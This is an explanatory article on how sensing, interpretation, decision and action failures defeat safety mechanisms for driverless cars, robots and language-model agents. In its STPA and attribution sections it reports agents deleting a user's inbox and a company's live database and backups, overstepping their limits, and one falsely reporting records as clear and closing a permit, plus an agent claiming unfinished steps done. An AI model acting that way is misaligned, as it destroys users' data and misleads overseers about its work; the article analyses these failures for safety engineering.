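# How sensing, interpretation, decision and action failures undermine safety policies for autonomous agents

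## The control cycle and what a safety policy assumes

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that pursues a goal without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots, drones, and programs that use a language model to read and answer someone's email. They all work in a repeating control cycle. The agent receives signals from the world (sensing), infers from them what the situation is and how it will develop (interpretation), chooses what to do (decision) and carries out the choice (action). The action changes the world, which changes the signals the agent receives in the next cycle.

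Agents of this kind can injure people, wreck equipment or destroy data, so designers give them a safety policy: a rule or mechanism that forbids or replaces actions that could cause harm. A ban on driving through red lights is a safety policy. So are a few lines of code that stop an email program from writing to strangers. (Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, uses "policy" for the program's whole way of choosing actions. Control engineers call that the controller, which avoids the muddle.)

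A safety policy depends on the rest of the control cycle. A car with mud on its camera or failed brakes can run a red light even though it has a sound rule against doing so. These failures are harder to catch than a badly written rule because reading the rule doesn't reveal them.

### One turn of the cycle

The four stages are a convention. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) calls them sense, understand, decide and act, and treats other schemes, such as observe–orient–decide–act, as broadly equivalent. It uses a barometer to distinguish sensing from interpretation. Measuring air pressure is sensing. Working out altitude from the pressure is interpretation, and it takes corrections for air temperature and for areas of high and low pressure, so the altitude can be wrong even when the barometer is working properly.

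Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes the hardware and software that a car uses in situations such as approaching a junction where a pedestrian is waiting. The sensing stage turns light and radio waves into images and range readings. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional picture, radar measures distance and speed even in rain or fog, and each of the company's Jaguar cars carries 29 cameras. The interpretation stage combines those readings with a detailed map that Waymo made in advance. It produces the car's exact position, a list of labelled objects (pedestrian, cyclist, traffic light and its colour) and several paths that each moving object might take. The decision stage uses this information to choose a trajectory, a speed, a lane and the steering needed. The action stage turns that plan into torque at the steering column and pressure at the brakes.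 The car's movement then changes what the sensors pick up a fraction of a second later.

The stages are functions, and one program may perform several of them. Some stages may run at more than one speed. Waymo (2026) reports that vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, reason well about unusual scenes but are too slow for real-time control. Its cars therefore use a fast path from the sensors for that control, and the slower model supplies hints about what an unusual scene means.

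Software agents follow the same cycle, though it looks different. *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* (2025), a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, uses an email agent as its example. The agent has tools, which are functions the model can ask the surrounding program to run, such as "fetchInbox" and "searchEmails". Suppose the user asks the agent to decline every meeting invitation for Friday. At the sensing stage, the program runs the inbox tool, which takes a mailbox and returns the text of some messages. The model then reads that text along with the user's request, the tool descriptions and the session history. It interprets this material by working out which messages are invitations and which Friday the user means. It expresses its decision as a tool call, such as a request to send a certain reply to a certain address. The surrounding program, not the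 model, executes the call and adds the result, either a confirmation or an error, to the text for the next turn. According to Anthropic's documentation, the loop repeats until the model produces an answer with no tool call.

The email agent interprets and decides in a single pass through the model. An engineer can print out where a car's software has placed the pedestrian, but the email agent keeps no separate record of what it has inferred. The closest thing an engineer can inspect is the decision state, which is the text the model is given when it chooses its next action.

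### The cycle in symbols

A short notation helps in keeping track of what goes wrong where. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use most of it for an aeroplane that steers itself along a taxiway:

s → o → ŝ → a → a′ → s⁺

The letter s stands for the true state of the agent and its surroundings, such as a plane's real position relative to the centre line. The observation o is the sensor output, here a camera image, and the same true state can produce many different images. A neural network uses the image to compute the state estimate ŝ (read "s-hat"), the agent's belief about s. The controller uses ŝ to choose an action a: left, right or straight on. The executed action a′ is what the machinery actually does. The next true state, s⁺, depends on s, a′ and some chance.

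Scarbro and colleagues have no a′ because their model assumes the plane always carries out the action the controller selects. Adding a separate symbol for the executed action lets us describe cases where the two differ, such as when brakes deliver half of what the computer commanded.

Harm depends on the true state s, for example on whether the plane actually leaves the tarmac. But the agent has no direct access to s. It chooses an action a based on its estimate ŝ, while the consequences follow from s and the action actually executed, a′. A safety policy inside the agent has the same limitation. It checks a against ŝ and assumes that this is equivalent to checking a′ against s.

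### Safe sets, shields and barrier functions

Formally, a safety rule states that something bad never happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples that the water in a tank never falls below one litre and that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. If such a rule is broken, there is a definite moment at which the breach can be identified. "The car eventually reaches York" is a different sort of requirement, because however long the car has been on the road, it could still arrive later.

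An agent can be obeying a safety rule and already be unable to avoid breaking it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it breaks no rule, but no driver or computer can prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the states that currently satisfy the rule from the safe set, which contains only the states where no harm has occurred and the agent can still avoid it. The safe set depends on the agent's abilities, so if two cars are at the same position and speed, one may be outside its safe set because its brakes are worn.

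A shield is a mechanism that allows only the actions it classifies as safe in the current state. Mathematically, it maps each state to a set of permitted actions. A simple shield for a lift permits {stay} when the doors are open and {stay, up, down} when they are closed. Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields into reinforcement learning and placed them either before the agent's choice, where the shield provides a list of safe actions, or after it, where the shield replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe. In both positions, the shield has to look ahead. If a car is heading for a cliff, the shield must slow it long before the edge, when nothing is visibly wrong.

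When outcomes depend partly on chance, the shield needs a risk threshold. Scarbro and colleagues permit an action if, with the best possible driving afterwards, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps is at most λ. If no action meets this condition, the agent is in what they call a stuck state and needs a fallback, such as stopping or handing over to a person.

The F-16's automatic ground-collision system is a working example of a shield, a mechanism that overrules the controller when safety requires it. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It did not need to detect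 that the pilot was unconscious. It compared the aircraft's state with what a recovery would need, and it would have done the same with a neural network at the controls. This is the main reason shields appeal to people who build learned controllers, who cannot verify a large network but may be able to verify a small mechanism that overrules it. Safety then depends entirely on that mechanism and the information it receives.

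Software agents have a comparable mechanism. Anthropic's documentation describes hooks, which are ordinary code that can block or alter a tool call before it runs. Its email example includes a check that raises an error for an invalid address and a warning for a recipient the user has never written to. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues for adopting the robotics mechanism itself and placing it inside the loop that selects actions. A hook of this kind is a shield in that it maps states to permitted actions. It rarely comes with a calculated safe set, because there are no known equations for how something like an inbox changes over time.

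For machines that move continuously, engineers often use a barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, show that the system stays inside as long as the controller's inputs obey one condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant (their version allows a more general increasing function). Deep inside the safe set h is large, and it may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all. The worst the condition allows is exponential decay towards zero, which never arrives.

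Drivers instinctively do roughly this when rolling a car towards a garage wall. Let h be the distance to the wall. Its rate of change is minus the speed, so the condition limits the speed to at most α times the distance. If α is 0.5 per second, the car may move at up to 5 m/s when it is ten metres from the wall and 1 m/s at two metres, and it must be stationary at the wall. The mechanism keeps the driver's input if it meets the limit and otherwise substitutes the closest input that does. If noise pushes the system slightly outside the safe set, h becomes negative and the same condition forces h to rise again.

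### Four assumptions

The safety proofs for shields and barrier functions apply to the true state s and to an action that takes effect as chosen. Extending the guarantee to a self-driving car or an email agent requires four further assumptions, roughly one for each stage of the control cycle.

**The signals are true and timely.** A reading can be accurate when the sensor takes it and false by the time the agent uses it. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotics, describes a robot that reaches for an object using an old position estimate after a human hand has entered the workspace. Each component has worked correctly, but late. Ordinary shields do not account for such delays. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, warns that ignoring observation delays can cause safety-critical failures, and builds shields that assume the worst-case delay.

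**The state estimate is right.** Scarbro and colleagues formalize this assumption as perfect perception, which requires that for every observation o that a true state s can produce, the estimate computed from o equals s. This is a severe demand, because the network must estimate the state correctly from every camera image, in any light. Given perfect perception, they prove that an agent that starts in a safe state, never gets stuck and obeys the shield for n steps reaches an unsafe state with probability at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. For λ = 0.0001 and 100 steps, the bound is about 1%. Without perfect perception the proof no longer holds, though a shield that allows for estimation error can recover a weaker guarantee.

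**The rule is present and governs the choice.** Control theorists seldom mention this assumption, because in a car the rule is compiled code that runs in every cycle. In a language-model agent, the rule is often just a sentence in the decision state, which can be lost. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, ran an OpenClaw agent on her real inbox after weeks of trouble-free use on a test inbox. She had told it to "confirm before acting" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It deleted the inbox, and she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. By her account in Fortune (2026), the agent had lost the original instruction.

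Anthropic's documentation for a different product describes how such a loss can happen. When a session grows too long, the software replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the session. The company advises keeping lasting rules in a file that the software adds to every request. The model will then receive the rule each time, but it may still not follow it. A hook runs outside the model's text, so it does not depend on the model following the rule.

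**A safety policy assumes that the chosen action is the one executed.** This assumption can fail because motors have limits, tyres slip, and commands can arrive too late. Hobbs and colleagues require every control law to stay within what the hardware can deliver, since a shield that assumes stronger braking than the car has will allow states from which the car cannot stop. Waymo evidently plans for execution failures too, as its cars have a full second braking system and a second steering motor with its own power supply.

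Gao and colleagues also require a valid model of how the machine moves, which could count as a fifth assumption, but the other four mostly cover it. The state estimate should include a wet road, and brakes that are weaker than the model predicts are a failure of execution. The assumptions can also fail together. If the shield reads the same camera as the controller, a single camera fault affects both. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists this as a common-cause failure.

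### A car approaching a stationary obstacle

One small calculation contains all four assumptions. A car is heading straight for a stationary obstacle, and the safety policy requires it to keep enough room to stop. During the reaction time, which covers everything from the light reaching the camera to the brakes biting, the car carries on at full speed and covers speed × reaction time. After that it brakes. A car that slows at a constant rate covers speed² / (2 × braking) before it stands still. So:

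required gap = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), a car with a reaction time of 0.5 s and a braking deceleration of 8 m/s² travels 7.5 m before it starts to brake and 14.1 m while braking, so it needs 21.6 m to stop.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) applies the same formula to a warehouse robot and adds a fixed margin. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s, braking of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the robot needs 0.95 m of clear space. If a pallet hides part of the aisle and only 0.8 m is reliably clear, the robot should not go, even if the planned movement looks sensible.

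The formula also yields a barrier function. Subtract the required gap from the actual gap and call the result h. It is positive while the car has room to spare and zero at 21.6 m. Working out its rate of change turns the barrier condition into a ceiling on acceleration:

acceleration ≤ (α × h − speed) / (reaction time + speed / braking)

With α at 0.5 per second, a car travelling at 15 m/s may not accelerate once the gap shrinks to 51.6 m. If it is still at that speed, it must brake at 2.4 m/s² or harder at 40 m, and at 6.3 m/s² or harder at 21.6 m. A simple shield would not intervene until 21.6 m and would then permit only full braking, so passengers would probably prefer the barrier function, which requires braking earlier and more gradually.

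The quantities in the comparison depend on different assumptions. The gap is estimated from sensor data, so it depends on accurate signals and correct interpretation. The speed is also part of the state estimate. For the reaction time and the braking figure, the policy assumes that the car responds within the stated time and brakes as hard as the stated figure. It also assumes that the rule is present and governs what the car does, since otherwise the comparison may not take place. The table shows the effect of each error on its own, for a car that starts to react when its software estimates the gap at 21.6 m.

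| What is wrong | Assumption that fails | Gap the car really needs | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle is 5 m nearer than estimated | True signals or right estimate | 21.6 m (it has 16.6 m) | 8.9 m/s |
| Speed is 17 m/s, not 15 | Right estimate | 26.6 m | 8.9 m/s |
| Reaction takes 1.0 s, not 0.5 | Timely signals | 29.1 m | 11.0 m/s |
| Brakes give 4 m/s², not 8 | Execution as chosen | 35.6 m | 10.6 m/s |
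| The car never makes the comparison | Rule present and governing | 21.6 m | 15 m/s |

Small errors in where a car starts braking can lead to surprisingly fast impacts. If the brakes work but the car starts braking a distance e too late, it hits the obstacle at √(2 × braking × e). Braking one metre too late means an impact at 4 m/s, and five metres too late means 8.9 m/s, well over half the original speed. These speeds are high because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres before it stops, and a car that brakes late hits the obstacle before it can travel them.

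A safety margin of five extra metres would just cover either of the first two errors alone, but not the slow reaction or the weak brakes. Errors can also coincide. A car that allowed for all four numerical errors at once would need about 58 m of clear road, nearly three times the original figure. On an ordinary day, with good brakes and clean sensors, it would brake much earlier than necessary.

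## Ways to locate where a failure began

A car's crash into a stationary obstacle looks much the same whether the range reading was wrong, the speed estimate was off, the computer was slow or the brakes were weak. Investigators need to find the cause because new brakes won't help a car that never detected the obstacle. They usually start with a model that divides the control cycle into parts, and the choice of model affects what they find.

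### Models that name the stages

The oldest model in robotics that divides a robot's work into stages is sense–plan–act. Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s, photographed a room, updated its internal map, planned a route on the map and followed it. An analyst can use this model to check whether the plan was sound given the map, and whether the robot carried it out. But the model has no separate stage for interpretation. If the camera captures a box and the software classifies it as a shadow, one analyst might call that a sensing failure and another a planning failure.

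John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, gave interpretation its own stage in his loop of observe, orient, decide and act. Orienting means interpreting observations using training, experience and expectations, and Boyd thought it was the most important stage. He also drew an arrow back from orientation to observation, because a pilot's beliefs affect where the pilot looks. A pilot who mistakes an approaching aircraft for a friendly one may never check its markings. In a record of the event, this would look like a missed observation, though the mistake began with the belief. The security researchers Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier have since used the loop to describe attacks on AI agents.

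*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts automated functions into four classes: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. A designer can automate each to a different degree. A collision-warning system, for example, acquires and analyses information but leaves the braking to the driver. The model therefore helps an analyst identify whether a person or the machine was performing the function that failed. If the driver brakes late after a correct warning, the failure is in a function the driver performed, but the analyst should still ask whether the driver had learned to ignore the buzzer after months of false alarms.

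The four-stage model from McDermid and colleagues at the University of York has a separate safety analysis for each half of the cycle. For sensing and understanding, they look for errors in the system's picture of the world that could lead to a dangerous decision. For deciding and acting, they assume that this picture is perfect and look for decisions that would still be undesirable. Both analyses feed into the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. Investigators can apply the same assumption after an incident by replaying it in simulation, giving the decision software the true positions of everything, and checking whether it makes the same choice. If it does, correcting the perception software alone would not have prevented the accident.

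| Model | Sensing | Interpretation | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense–plan–act | Sense | No separate stage | Plan | Act |
| Boyd | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | Information acquisition | Information analysis | Decision and action selection | Action implementation |
| McDermid and colleagues | Sense | Understand | Decide | Act |

### STPA: looking at the controls between the parts

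An analyst using a stage model looks for the part that broke. But some accidents happen because of how the parts control one another, even though each part does what its designers intended. Nancy Leveson of MIT and her colleagues developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such problems, ideally before an accident.

*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) argues for this way of thinking about language-model agents, using a distinction from research on human error. Under the "person approach", an organisation blames whoever made the mistake and retrains them, just as a developer might retrain a language model after an incident. Under the "system approach", it also changes the surroundings so that inevitable mistakes do less damage, for example by restricting what the model's tools can do.

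STPA has four steps. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draws the control structure, works out how each command in it could be unsafe, and then asks what could cause each unsafe command. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at the company PocketOS that can illustrate these steps. A Cursor coding agent was doing a routine task in staging, the area developers use for testing. It had an access token for Railway, the service that hosted the company's data. The token was meant for managing domain names, but it could also be used to delete live data. The agent deleted the live database and all its volume-level backups in about nine seconds.

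In step 1, the analyst identifies losses and hazards. Here, the loss is the company's data, and the hazard is a state in which both the live database and its backups are gone. The analyst then turns the hazard into a constraint, for example that no single command may remove both.

**Step 2** describes the control structure. People at the company give the agent tasks and credentials. The agent sends commands to Railway's programming interface, which checks the token and carries out the command on the storage. The interface sends responses back to the agent, and the agent reports to the people. In Leveson's terms, the people, the agent and the interface are all controllers, because each can permit or prevent what happens below it.

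**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command in the diagram and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "delete this storage", they might be:

| How the command could be unsafe | What it would mean in this system |
|---|---|
| The agent gives it when it should not | The agent deletes live data while working on a test task |
| The agent fails to give it when it should | A copy of confidential live data stays on a test server |
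| The agent gives it too early or out of order | The agent deletes the data before anyone has confirmed a separate backup |
| The command stays in force too long | The deletion carries on from the database to its backups |

At PocketOS, the agent deleted live data during a test task, and the backups were also lost. The analyst keeps the other entries because the same system could produce them later.

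**Step 4** is to look for the causes of each unsafe command by checking every part of the loop. The agent may have misidentified the storage or the token as belonging to the test system. The decision state would show whether the agent had any text to the contrary, and the token's extra authority was apparently not visible. The interface accepted a domain-management token for a deletion because the token formally carried that authority. Nobody could have noticed, understood and stopped the deletion in nine seconds. The access that reached the database also reached its backups.

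These causes suggest three remedies, each of which would have limited the damage however badly the agent reasoned. Tokens could authorise only the job they are issued for, the interface could delay large deletions or require a second approval, and access to the backups could require a different credential. Retraining the agent would address only its mistaken belief, if it had one.

STPA produces a list of possible causes but doesn't rank them by likelihood, and the quality of the list depends on the diagram. An analyst who left the token out of the diagram would probably have blamed the agent and looked no further. The right diagram is also much easier to draw once you know the outcome. Leveson's companion method, CAST, uses the same kind of diagram to investigate past accidents.

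### When errors add up to a failure

The logs of a driverless car that crashed will contain many errors that had nothing to do with the crash. For example, an object detector may miss a parked van in one camera frame and find it again in the next. The first error in the log is therefore a poor guide to where the failure began. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, deal with this by analysing sequences of errors. STEAM refines the cause-and-effect model in ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that covers harm from components that work as built but are not good enough for the situation.

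In STEAM, some condition on the road, such as fog, exposes a weakness in a component. The component then produces a run of errors, which may cause a run of errors in the next component, and so on from perception to prediction to planning. If the run is long or severe enough, the car behaves dangerously, for instance by failing to brake, but this causes harm only if something is in the car's path.

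Czarnecki and Kuwajima give the example of a car travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary vehicle 117.5 m away. The car plans to brake at 1 m/s² and stop five metres short, though it can brake at up to 8 m/s². If the braking cuts out from time to time, the car accelerates at 1 m/s² during each gap, up to its original speed. They calculate that if the gaps total less than 1.97 seconds, the car never hits the vehicle, whenever the gaps occur, because it brakes harder afterwards.

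Timing matters a great deal for longer gaps. In one simulated approach, two gaps of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds, four seconds in all, lead to an impact at 6 m/s. A single gap of 2.39 seconds does the same if it comes at the worst moment. For a crash that only just happens, the calculated worst moment is late in the approach, when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is some 8 m from the obstacle. Two seconds without brakes at the start of the approach make little difference, even though the car covers 30 m, because it can still stop where it planned to by braking at about 1.4 m/s² instead of 1 m/s².

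Investigators can use this to separate the errors that mattered from those that did not. They first find the moment the car left its safe set, when stopping would have required decelerating at more than 8 m/s², and then look for the run of errors that led to it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima do this in advance by starting from a possible crash and working back to the error patterns that could cause it. Engineers can then determine how long a detector can safely miss an obstacle.

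They also point out that perception is the only one of these functions with a ground truth. Investigators can compare the detector's output with what was on the road. A prediction should cover the plausible futures, so leaving out a turn that another driver might well have made is an error even if that driver went straight on. Whether a plan was wrong depends on what the analyst considers good driving. Perception errors are therefore probably the easiest to find and prove, so they may be overrepresented in accident reports.

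### Failures between a person and a machine

Many agents work with a person who has their own control cycle. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) draw two of Boyd's loops side by side, one for the human and one for the machine. They took the idea from a 2022 paper by LaMonica and colleagues and added a method for finding failures. The analyst draws the activities of both, marks each point where one passes something to the other, and goes through a general list of possible failures at that point. The analyst then adapts the list to the task and traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

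Larwood and colleagues use the example of an invented airport where an AI system recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. It was inspired by a real event in December 2023, when a controller with a complex and heavy workload missed an earlier chance to land an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. In the invented version, an aircraft asks for an unplanned landing, and the controller and the AI each work out where to fit it in. The AI's decision then becomes one more thing for the controller to observe. Larwood and colleagues note that this handover could fail if the recommended sequence keeps changing, if the controller can't make sense of it, or if understanding it takes more time than the controller has.

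Investigators can trace an AI's incomprehensible recommendation forward to its effects and back to its causes. The controller may follow the recommendation without understanding it, or ignore it and, after a few such cases, stop reading the AI's advice altogether. The cause may be data at the edge of what the AI's designers planned for, or the AI may change its answer in response to tiny changes in the input. Adding a component that ignores small changes would help only with the second cause.

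A safety analysis of the AI alone could miss all this, since a recommendation can be correct and on time but still useless to a busy controller. But Larwood and colleagues use the airport only as an illustration, and they did not test whether analysts find more problems with the method than without it.

### The earliest-corruption rule

When an investigation finds several causes, someone compiling statistics has to decide where to record the failure. *Towards Safe World Models* proposes a rule for this. The paper surveys agents that have a world model, a learned model that predicts what each possible action would lead to, and divides their operation into six stages. Sensing falls under "data and observations". Interpretation covers two stages, "state and memory" (the agent's estimate of the present) and "dynamics and imagination" (its prediction of possible futures). Decision corresponds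 to "evaluation and planning", and action to "action and control". The last stage, "feedback and update", covers what the agent records and learns from the outcome.

Under the rule, an analyst assigns a failure to the earliest stage at which a safety-relevant object became corrupted. An "object" here is something like an observation, a state estimate, a predicted outcome or a ranking of plans. The analyst records the later effects as propagation, so a single fault does not count as five. The survey's distinctions come out like this:

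| What went wrong | Stage where the failure began |
|---|---|
| A sensor reading carries the wrong time | Data and observations |
| The readings are fine, but the agent still remembers the obstacle in its old position | State and memory |
| The model is too confident about an unfamiliar action | Dynamics and imagination |
| The model predicts the danger correctly, and the planner ignores it | Evaluation and planning |
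| The plan is sound, but the motor responds differently | Action and control |

The rule is clear and easy to apply when the records are good, but it has at least two weak points, even for systems with separate stages. One is that "data and observations" includes the model's training data. If a robot mispredicts a skid because its training data contained no wet floors, the failure began with the data. But one could describe almost any mistake by a learned component as a gap in its training, which would place nearly every failure in the same stage. The survey guards against this by assigning an error to a later stage if it arose despite adequate data, but it is hard to prove that the data was adequate.

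The word "earliest" is also ambiguous, because it can mean first in the order of the stages or first in time. At PocketOS, the agent's choice to delete the storage belongs to evaluation and planning. The token's excessive authority belongs to action and control, a later stage, where the survey lists authority among the things to protect. But the token had that authority before the agent started work. The survey's wording favours the order of the stages, which in this case would direct attention away from the token's authority, the easier problem to fix.

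The rule is even harder to apply to systems trained end to end. Suppose a single neural network takes in camera images and puts out steering and braking commands, and the car hits a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a van. The logs show that the images were sharp and arrived on time, and that the brakes did what the network commanded, which rules out the camera and the brakes. But the network has no list of objects, stored predictions or ranked plans to inspect, so the logs don't show whether it failed to detect the pedestrian, predicted that the pedestrian would stop, or gave too little weight to the risk.

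The survey defines the stages as functions rather than modules, so they still apply. Where the evidence does not identify a single starting point, the survey leaves the attribution "unresolved or set-valued". For this car, the attribution would be a set containing state, prediction and planning, and possibly the training data.

Experiments can narrow down the stages where the failure may have begun. Investigators could replay the scene with the pedestrian in full view from the start. If the car now brakes, it probably lacked information about the pedestrian in the original scene. They could also train a probe, a small separate model that predicts from the network's internal activity whether a pedestrian is present. If the probe succeeds, the network had the information but may not have used it, so investigators would also need to alter that activity and see whether the braking changes. The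 survey calls for evidence of this kind before attributing the failure to the state stage. These experiments require access to the network and a lot of work, and they may still leave two possible stages.

Language-model agents have the same problem, because they interpret and decide in a single pass. A test run in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this. The agent handles building permits, and a second model plays a user who wants one of them closed quickly. According to a summary in the file, all inspections have passed. The agent looks up the original records, which show that a fire-safety inspection is still pending. On the next turn it writes that its check found no blocking discrepancy, and on the turn after, it closes the permit.

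Jia and colleagues mark the closing of the permit as the earliest unsafe step. Under the earliest-corruption rule, the failure began one turn earlier, with the false statement about the records. The lookup worked, so sensing did not fail. The model may have misread the records (an interpretation failure) or read them correctly and given in to the user (a decision failure). The transcript fits both explanations, and asking the agent is unlikely to settle the question because agents can misreport what they did. Bellay and colleagues give the example of an agent that carries out only the first and last steps of a five-step task but reports completing all five.

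### Counts of where failures arise

Several groups have nevertheless counted failures by stage or cause. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the earliest-corruption rule. The team collected 142 failed runs by three OpenAI models on airline bookings, shop orders, file handling, customer records and medical records, then divided each task into subtasks and classified the first one that failed.

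The breakdown for one of the models, GPT-4.1, covers 53 failures. In 16, the agent did not find the information it needed or lost track of where it was. In 25, it had the information but used it wrongly. In the other 12, it reached its limit on turns or text. Only four of the 53 involved breaking a business rule, such as an airline's limits on changing a booking. In most cases the agent simply failed to complete the task, so we can learn fairly little about safety from them.

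Song and colleagues also reran some of the failed operations, such as averaging a list of times, giving the model only the relevant information. The model then got them right consistently, so they conclude that clutter in the agent's context caused the mistakes. A count of failed subtasks would not have revealed this. When they improved the tools in the medical tasks, failures to find information fell from ten to none, but four runs exceeded their limits, where none had before. Counting only the first failure therefore misses problems that would have appeared once it was fixed.

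Jia and colleagues counted unsafe behaviour. They ran 12 models through 1,072 simulated scenarios, each with two versions of the instructions, and analysed 170 of the episodes that a judging model had labelled unsafe. Four causes covered 143 of them:

| Main cause | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Weak reasoning about what the agent had authority to do | 48 |
| Giving in to pressure from the user | 40 |
| Misinterpreting the context | 29 |
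| Failing to think through the consequences | 26 |

Most of these look like decision failures, a result the test's design made likely. The tools were simulated, so they could seldom fail the way real tools do, and a model playing the user applied pressure in every scenario. The labels are also uncertain. On a sample of 160 episodes, individual human annotators agreed with the judging model 78% of the time and with each other 80% of the time.

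Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from outside the laboratory, drawn from two public databases, into 12 types of breakdown between people and agents. The most common was an agent going beyond what the user thought they had delegated (261 incidents). In 224, people could not tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it, and in 152 an error went unnoticed until it had affected something else. An incident can have several types, so the counts for all 12 add up to 1,142. About two thirds of the incidents involved systems with little autonomy, many of them chatbots. Wang and colleagues warn that the figures reflect what people reported, not how often each type happens.

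*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used Boyd's stages directly. It tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions about US military law, rules of engagement and ethics. It reports that the models are more reliable at observing, which here means picking out facts in a written scenario, than at orienting and deciding, where they have to weigh competing values. The evidence for this is thin, though the claim sounds plausible. The paper gives no score for each stage, and its results by category don't fit the claim very well. "Operational moral reasoning", which it places under observing, was among the weakest categories. Recognising hostile intent, which it places under orienting, and weapons control status, under deciding, were among the strongest. Most of the models were also small or are now out of date.

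Fewer counts of this kind exist for physical robots. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz reviewed 445 dives by Sentry, a robot that surveys the deep sea. In 192 dives something departed from the plan, but only 24 missions failed. Two language models used written dive reports to classify the causes as hardware, software, environment or human error. The models agreed fully on 264 of 387 classifications, and the researchers settled the rest. No category accounted for a majority. These categories don't identify the stage that failed, because a hardware fault could cause a sensing failure by flooding a sensor or an action failure by stopping a thruster.

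These numbers can't be added together to show which stage fails most, because they count different things: failed office tasks, unsafe test episodes, news reports, exam answers and dives. A "failure" on a Sentry dive can be a harmless change of plan, whereas each of Wang and colleagues' incidents involved actual failure or harm. Wang and colleagues also list incidents under several headings, while Song and colleagues allow only one heading per run.

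The two schemes can also put the same event in different categories. Song and colleagues' scheme would probably class the building permit case as a failure to process a tool's output, because the agent had the right records and drew the wrong conclusion. Wang and colleagues' scheme would class it as an agent exceeding its authority. A pooled table would therefore count the case under either interpretation or decision, depending on which team coded it.

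Even with a shared scheme, failure totals would not show which stage is least reliable, because some stages have far more opportunities to fail. Song and colleagues partly solve this by dividing the number of times a subtask failed by the number of times it came up. In the airline tasks, this singled out the step in which the agent judges whether a customer may change a booking. Comparing whole stages would require the same calculation for every stage, on agents doing the same work under the same conditions.

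## Sensing failures

A sensing failure occurs when the signals that reach an agent are false, missing or out of date, even if the software that uses them is flawless. If a camera delivers a sharp picture of a cyclist but the software labels the cyclist a lamp post, that is an interpretation failure. When the signals are wrong, a shield can approve a dangerous action while working exactly as designed.

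### Five ways a signal can be wrong

Every sensing failure violates the assumption that signals are true and timely. Distinguishing the types of failure is useful because an agent can notice some much more easily than others.

| Kind of failure | What breaks | Can the agent notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Truth, by a small random amount | Yes, from the scatter of the readings |
| Steady bias | Truth, by the same amount every time | Not from that sensor alone |
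| Missing data | There is no current signal | Yes, unless silence can also mean "nothing there" |
| Late data | Timeliness | Yes, if each reading carries a reliable time stamp |
| Forged data | Truth, by whatever amount the forger chooses | Seldom from that sensor alone |

Noise is the easiest sensing failure to tolerate because averaging many readings cancels most of it, though averaging doesn't remove a steady bias. Averaging also adds delay. At 15 m/s, the average of the last second's range readings describes the gap as it was about half a second ago, when the car was 7.5 m further back. Filters that account for the car's own motion avoid most of this delay.

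Missing data is dangerous when the software treats it as a sign that nothing is wrong. A lidar that receives no returning pulse may be facing an empty road or a glass wall that let the light through.

Forging a sensor signal can be surprisingly easy. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) list known attacks on drones, including false satellite-positioning signals and sound waves that disturb the motion sensor. A common defence is to monitor each sensor for statistically unusual readings. They point out that this defence fails if the attacker records genuine readings and replays them later, because the replayed readings look normal even though they are no longer accurate.

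### Five metres short

The car from the earlier example travels at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and needs 21.6 m to stop. Suppose its range sensor overstates distances by 2 m, and each reading is 0.2 s older than the policy allows for, in which time the car covers 3 m. When the measured gap is 21.6 m, the real gap is 16.6 m, and the car hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s. It would hit at 5.7 m/s with the bias alone and at 6.9 m/s with the delay alone.

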